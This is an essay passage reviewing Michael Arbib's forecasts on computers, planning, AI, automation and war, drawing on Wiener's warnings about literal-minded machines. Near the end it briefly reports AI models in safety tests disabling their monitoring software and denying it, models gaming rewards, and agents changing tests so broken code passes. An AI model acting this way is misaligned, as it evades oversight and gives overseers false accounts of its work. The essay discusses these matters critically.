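Arbib thought citizens would also need better everyday information, and he expected them to get it partly through home computers. He correctly predicted that a growing share of people in developed countries would have one within a few years.

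Arbib imagined people reading a personal newspaper on a screen at breakfast. They would order a columnist from one paper, foreign coverage from another and gossip from their home town, and they could ask questions, such as who a senator in a story was. A bomb in a visiting diplomat's briefcase had just killed the president of North Yemen, and Arbib guaranteed that nobody in the room would ever read whether the diplomat had known about it. Readers can now look up an old story like that in minutes.

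People can also assemble their own news, but companies now do much of the selecting. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* notes that the web alerts people to information likely to interest them. Arbib realised that most readers would want somebody to put together a package of news and entertainment for them. He didn't discuss what might happen if the people choosing its contents wanted above all to keep them reading.

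His "dynamic library" would ask readers what they needed and guide them to it. He thought this would take an enormous amount of work, because librarians would have to study common questions and build menus for them one by one. He said nobody could just throw a box of library cards at the computer and say, "eat that". Developers of AI language models have since done something surprisingly close to that by training programs on huge amounts of text. People can now ask a chatbot a question in ordinary words and follow it up, although the answer may be wrong. Arbib correctly expected this kind of conversation, but it did not require the hand-built menus he thought necessary.

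He also expected communication to cost more than computing. A long-distance call to a data bank in Washington would be far too expensive for most people. For text, he saw a solution in packet switching. People type slowly, so a computer can store what they type for a second or so and send it in a short burst, leaving the line free for others between bursts. Text would then cost almost nothing. He thought voice and video would still be too expensive, so people would fetch a book or a video cassette instead.

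This forecast held for a couple of decades, when people rented films on cassettes and discs. But engineers kept increasing the capacity of networks, and the same packet switching now carries calls and films. In *Political Freedom Part 2*, Benkler describes "the practical elimination of communications costs", which had been a barrier to speaking across social boundaries. Arbib had thought mainly about the cost of getting information, but cheap communication also let ordinary people publish it.

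### Can citizens run the plans?

Citizens did gain access to some planning models. In 1972 Hayes had no way to explore the World3 model. Twenty years later he could run it on a desktop computer, and for his 2012 article he translated the whole program, line by line, into a language that web browsers can run. He put it online for anyone to use. He could already change the model's settings when he ran it, but he learned how many decisions its supporting equations contained only when he rebuilt it. The work did not increase his confidence in the model's predictions.

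Hayes closely resembles the citizen Arbib imagined. But he is unusual in having written about the model for decades, and no government had to answer his criticisms.

Governments have opened a few of their models to the public. In 2010 Britain's energy department published its 2050 Calculator, and an updated version, the MacKay Carbon Calculator, followed in 2020. Anyone can choose how far the country should change its transport, heating and power stations, and see the effect on emissions. Users can explore goals as well as methods, which Arbib would probably have liked. But a user who finds a ridiculous result has no right to a reply, and ministers can ignore the choices people make.

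## What did he expect of artificial intelligence, automation and computers in war?

To question planning programs, citizens need to know what programs can do and how they go wrong. Arbib knew this subject firsthand because his own research was close to artificial intelligence. The 1984 edition has a chapter on artificial intelligence.

In Arbib's contents list, the chapter's overview of the brain is followed directly by "cooperative computation", in which many processes work at once, each with part of the information, and exchange messages until they reach an answer. No central process controls them. Suppose someone says a word over the noise of a fan. A process that handles sounds can't distinguish "bear" from "pear", but one that handles meaning has the information that the conversation is about fruit, and together they arrive at "pear". The Information Philosopher's *Michael Arbib* mentions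 a lengthy defence of this idea by Arbib and David Kaplan, which applied it to how the brain handles language and led to a book in 1982.

The chapter then covers robots and language. It starts with scene analysis, which means working out from a camera image which objects are in view and where they are. It then moves to planning, which is easiest to explain with toy blocks, and then to speech understanding, which is similar to scene analysis but works from sounds to meaning.

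### Planning with blocks

A planning program looks for a series of actions that will turn the present situation into the one somebody has asked for. Researchers often tried out such programs on blocks on a table, because a program could hold a complete description of them. Suppose a red block and a green block stand on the table, with a blue block on top of the green one. A user asks for the red block to go on the green one, and the program has two rules:

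- To put one block on another, clear the top of both, then make the move.
- To clear the top of a block, check whether anything is standing on it. If so, clear the top of that thing first, then move it to the table.

The red block is already clear, but the green one has the blue block on it. Nothing is on the blue block, so the program moves it to the table and then puts the red block on the green one. If a yellow block had been on top of the blue one, the second rule would have applied itself again to clear the blue block, and the plan would have had three moves instead of two. Programmers call such a rule recursive.

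The chapter also covers conversation with a computer about a world of blocks. The best-known program for this was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. Users could type orders and questions in ordinary English, including questions about why the program had moved something. It worked so well largely because its world contained almost nothing except blocks.

Expert systems applied the same approach to more useful subjects, using rules from human specialists. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Computers and Society in the Past Half Century*, recalls AI as a fairly obscure academic specialty until recently, with expert systems among its few prominent commercial uses. In Portland, Arbib mentioned a "consultation system" that he and his audience had discussed that morning, which was probably an expert system. He thought people should be able to ask such a system why it had reached a decision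 and what factors went into it. A program with explicit rules can provide this explanation by listing the rules it used.

Arbib expected programs to improve as people added knowledge to them. He described a program that tries one alternative and, if it fails, goes back and tries another. He said that the more we know, the more complicated we can make the program, but that we should check occasionally that it is "still manageable".

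AI developers have since found a way to avoid much of that work. The models behind today's chatbots learn from huge amounts of data, so nobody has to write their rules one by one. They can discuss almost any subject and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Scene analysis has also moved out of the laboratory, from tables of blocks to streets, which have far more in them. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). But California had just barred them from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

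The new systems are worse at explaining their answers, which Arbib wanted the consultation system to do. A chatbot will readily give reasons for an answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it, and the chatbot has no list of rules to check them against.

### Mind and mechanism

Chapter 5's section on the brain ends with "Mind and Mechanism". Arbib's view is that the brain is not a computer "in the current technological sense", and Bioscience Technology's *From Cognitive Neuroscience to Computing Architectures* (2010) repeats it. This view allows for machines that are more like brains. Today's models are artificial neural networks, distant descendants of the simplified nerve cells that Arbib studied as a student, but they are still very unlike a brain.

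In the autumn of 1983, shortly before the second edition came out, Arbib and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh, where they asked, among other things, whether anyone could design a computer with free will. In the book that followed, *The Construction of Reality*, Arbib and Hesse (1986) describe a person's knowledge as a network of "schemas" in the head, and combine this with an account of how societies construct language, science, ideology and religion. On that view, a theory of the mind has to cover more than what happens inside one person's head.

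The chapter on free will is mainly Hesse's work. According to The Information Philosopher's summary, chance events in the brain may be necessary for free will but aren't sufficient, because it is as hard to hold someone responsible for a quantum jump as for a chain of predetermined states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that chance might help produce the options a person considers, and that the person then chooses among them by reasoning. Hesse replied that this only moves the problem to an earlier step, since something must already have decided which considerations to admit and how to weigh them.

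If that is right, a programmer can't make a computer responsible for its choices by adding a random number generator. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, and that doesn't make them responsible for what they write.

### The wish for no more unhappiness

A planning program needs a goal, and Arbib thought people were bad at stating goals. He gave the Portland audience what he called his "ultimate example". In it, people wish that mankind should never have another day of unhappiness, and the "all-knowing uncaring computers" immediately start a nuclear war that kills everyone by nightfall. When Arbib added, "Your wish was granted," the audience laughed.

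A little arithmetic shows why the wish really is satisfied:

total unhappy days = number of people × average unhappy days per person

The wisher wanted to bring the second number down to zero. The computers brought the first one down to zero instead, which gives the same total. The wisher took it for granted that people would still be around to be happy, so never mentioned it. A program that plans with blocks can go wrong in the same way. If a user asks it to make sure nothing is standing on the green block, and it can throw blocks away, it may throw away the green one.

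Arbib describes the computers as all-knowing, so they presumably know what people meant, and a fuller explanation wouldn't help. He also describes them as uncaring, so they have no reason to act on that meaning when the words allow something quicker. Adding a condition that nobody may die would rule out the war, but the computers could then keep everyone permanently drugged.

Arbib said that many fairy tales make this point. Norbert Wiener had been using the same tales to warn about machines since the 1950s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that anyone who gets three wishes must be very careful with them. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", meaning the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism interested him, not particularly the music.

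In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. A man soon arrives from the factory where their son works, tells them that their son has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear a knocking in the dark, and use their last wish to send the ghost away. Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and expected automation to be just as literal. If you program a machine to win a war game, it may exterminate your own side to do so, unless your definition of victory includes your side's survival.

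Arbib probably got at least part of his example from Wiener, his former adviser, though he didn't mention him in the lecture. Wiener finished *God and Golem* in 1963, the year of Arbib's doctorate, and the book, like Arbib's example, combines a badly worded wish with a war of extermination.

Wiener seems to have changed his mind about machines that learn. In the earlier book, he thought that a machine that couldn't learn would be completely literal-minded, while one that could learn might make decisions its owner would never have accepted. In *God and Golem*, he instead expected literal-mindedness "in particular" from devices that learn. The later warning is more useful today because developers train AI models by rewarding results, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

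His remedy was feedback. We usually get what we want by checking our progress and turning back if something looks wrong. He thought the danger was much greater with a machine that nobody could inspect until it had finished. Arbib's loop between the public, politicians and planners works similarly, but slowly. He said it could take voters a few years to find out they had asked for the wrong thing. That is soon enough to repeal a bad tax law, but too late to stop a plan that does irreversible damage on the first day.

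### Was Arbib predicting a machine takeover?

The computers in Arbib's story do exactly what people ask, and he was not predicting that machines would revolt. He told the story to explain why voters can be unhappy with a plan they chose. In everyday life, the same problem arises with human planners who are doing their best. Wiener likewise warned that "machines of flesh and blood", such as government bureaus and corporations, also give wrong answers to people who ask the wrong questions. Wiener thought the real danger of a governing machine was that some people would use it to control the rest.

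The British cybernetician Frank George did worry about machines taking over. His *Machine takeover* (George, 1977), published the same year as Arbib's first edition, described a society that was changing without people being aware of it. Peter Will (1978), an IBM researcher who reviewed the book for *American Scientist*, recommended its account of data banks, poor security and the blackmail they made possible, but found George relentlessly pessimistic. Will thought George "wanders off base" in arguing that if AI took over the world, the result would be totalitarian, and that all the components of an intelligent system already existed in principle and only needed integrating.

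Will was right about the components, since the systems of 2026 depend on training methods and amounts of computing power that nobody had in 1977. But George's larger worry no longer looks so eccentric. In safety tests, AI models have sometimes disabled the software meant to monitor them and then denied it. Those models did more than follow a badly worded order, though the testers set up the situations on purpose, so this is a long way from a takeover.

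Arbib's problem is much more common. An agent told to fix a program until it passes its tests may change the tests instead, which satisfies the instruction but leaves the program broken. Anyone who looks only at the test results will think the agent has succeeded.

### Automation and individuality

Arbib's section on work covers the Industrial Revolution, the assembly line, automation, the unions, cars and the office. The effect on jobs was already an old worry. In 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would put people out of work. By 1963 Wiener thought that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

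In Portland, Arbib discussed the assembly line mainly from the customer's side. As an example of how computers can "mass-produce individuality", he described cars built with the seats, trim and engine each buyer had chosen. On a traditional line, variety is expensive because someone has to stop and reset the machinery for each change. A computer-controlled machine only needs different instructions for the next car. Arbib added that buyers could choose only within the range on offer. He didn't discuss what it would be like to work on the new line or how many workers it would need.

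Computers also changed offices in ways that even experts missed. In the early 1970s, when Mowshowitz was drafting a book on a mainframe's word-processing system, the director of a computer centre told him that word processing wasted resources better spent on differential equations. Mowshowitz also points out that managers can build their control into the software that every branch of an organisation uses, without taking part in local decisions. A bank clerk might then deal with each customer individually but have no say in whether the customer gets a loan.

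### Jobs for people who can program

Over lunch in Portland, people had been asking whether computers would take away all the jobs. Arbib answered that computing kept creating a need for new specialists, so there would be "lots of jobs as long as you've learned how to program".

He had good reasons to expect a demand for programmers. IBM had just finished an operating system, the software that manages a computer's basic work, and he thought it had taken about 200 person-years. At his figure of $20,000 per person-year, that comes to $4 million. After a program is finished, programmers still have to correct mistakes and adapt it to new needs. When a credit card company starts doing business abroad, for example, they have to add currency conversion.

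This was a good forecast for a long time, and until recently computing was one of the fastest-growing fields in American higher education. But it depended on people having to write the programs, and AI models can now write much of a program from a description in plain English. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do and check the result, so programmers aren't redundant. But a company may need fewer people for that than it once needed to write the code, unless it wants much more software because software is cheaper.

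The evidence on people who never learned to program is mixed. Revelio Labs reported in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to "AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?" (The Straits Times, November 2026). Arbib's lunchtime answer had little to offer call centre workers who have to take a pay cut.

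### Computers in war

The textbook's section on war covers guided missiles, sensor arrays and "Some Moral Issues". A guided missile is a feedback system, like a thermostat. Some cruise missiles, for example, carry a map of ground height along their route. They measure the height of the ground below, compare it with the map and correct their course, which requires no information about who is at the target.

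A sensor array is a set of detectors, spread over an area, that send signals to a computer. During the Vietnam War the US Air Force dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, and a computer centre in Thailand used their signals to find targets for bombers. The microphones could pick up a truck's engine but couldn't reveal what the truck was carrying.

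Arbib said nothing about such weapons in his afternoon lecture, which mentions nuclear war only in the wish. Wiener had written about the moral issues in detail. During the Second World War he worked on predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns, and afterwards refused to do military work. In *God and Golem* he suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He argued that a learning machine needs experience, and nobody has experienced a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, so the machine would have to learn from war games based on guesses, often made by people whose jobs depended on such a war seeming survivable.

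Wiener also thought that people would use machines to escape responsibility. An official who has to make a terrible decision can leave it to a device that he doesn't fully understand but that seems objective. This worry applies even if the machine works perfectly and a person still presses the button.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement directly addresses Wiener's suspicion about learning machines, but it does not cover other weapons.

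Human control could also mean very little in practice. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's list of targets formally controls the decision but has little time to check the list. Wiener said he would hate to ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree, but such a handle is only useful if the driver sees the tree in time.
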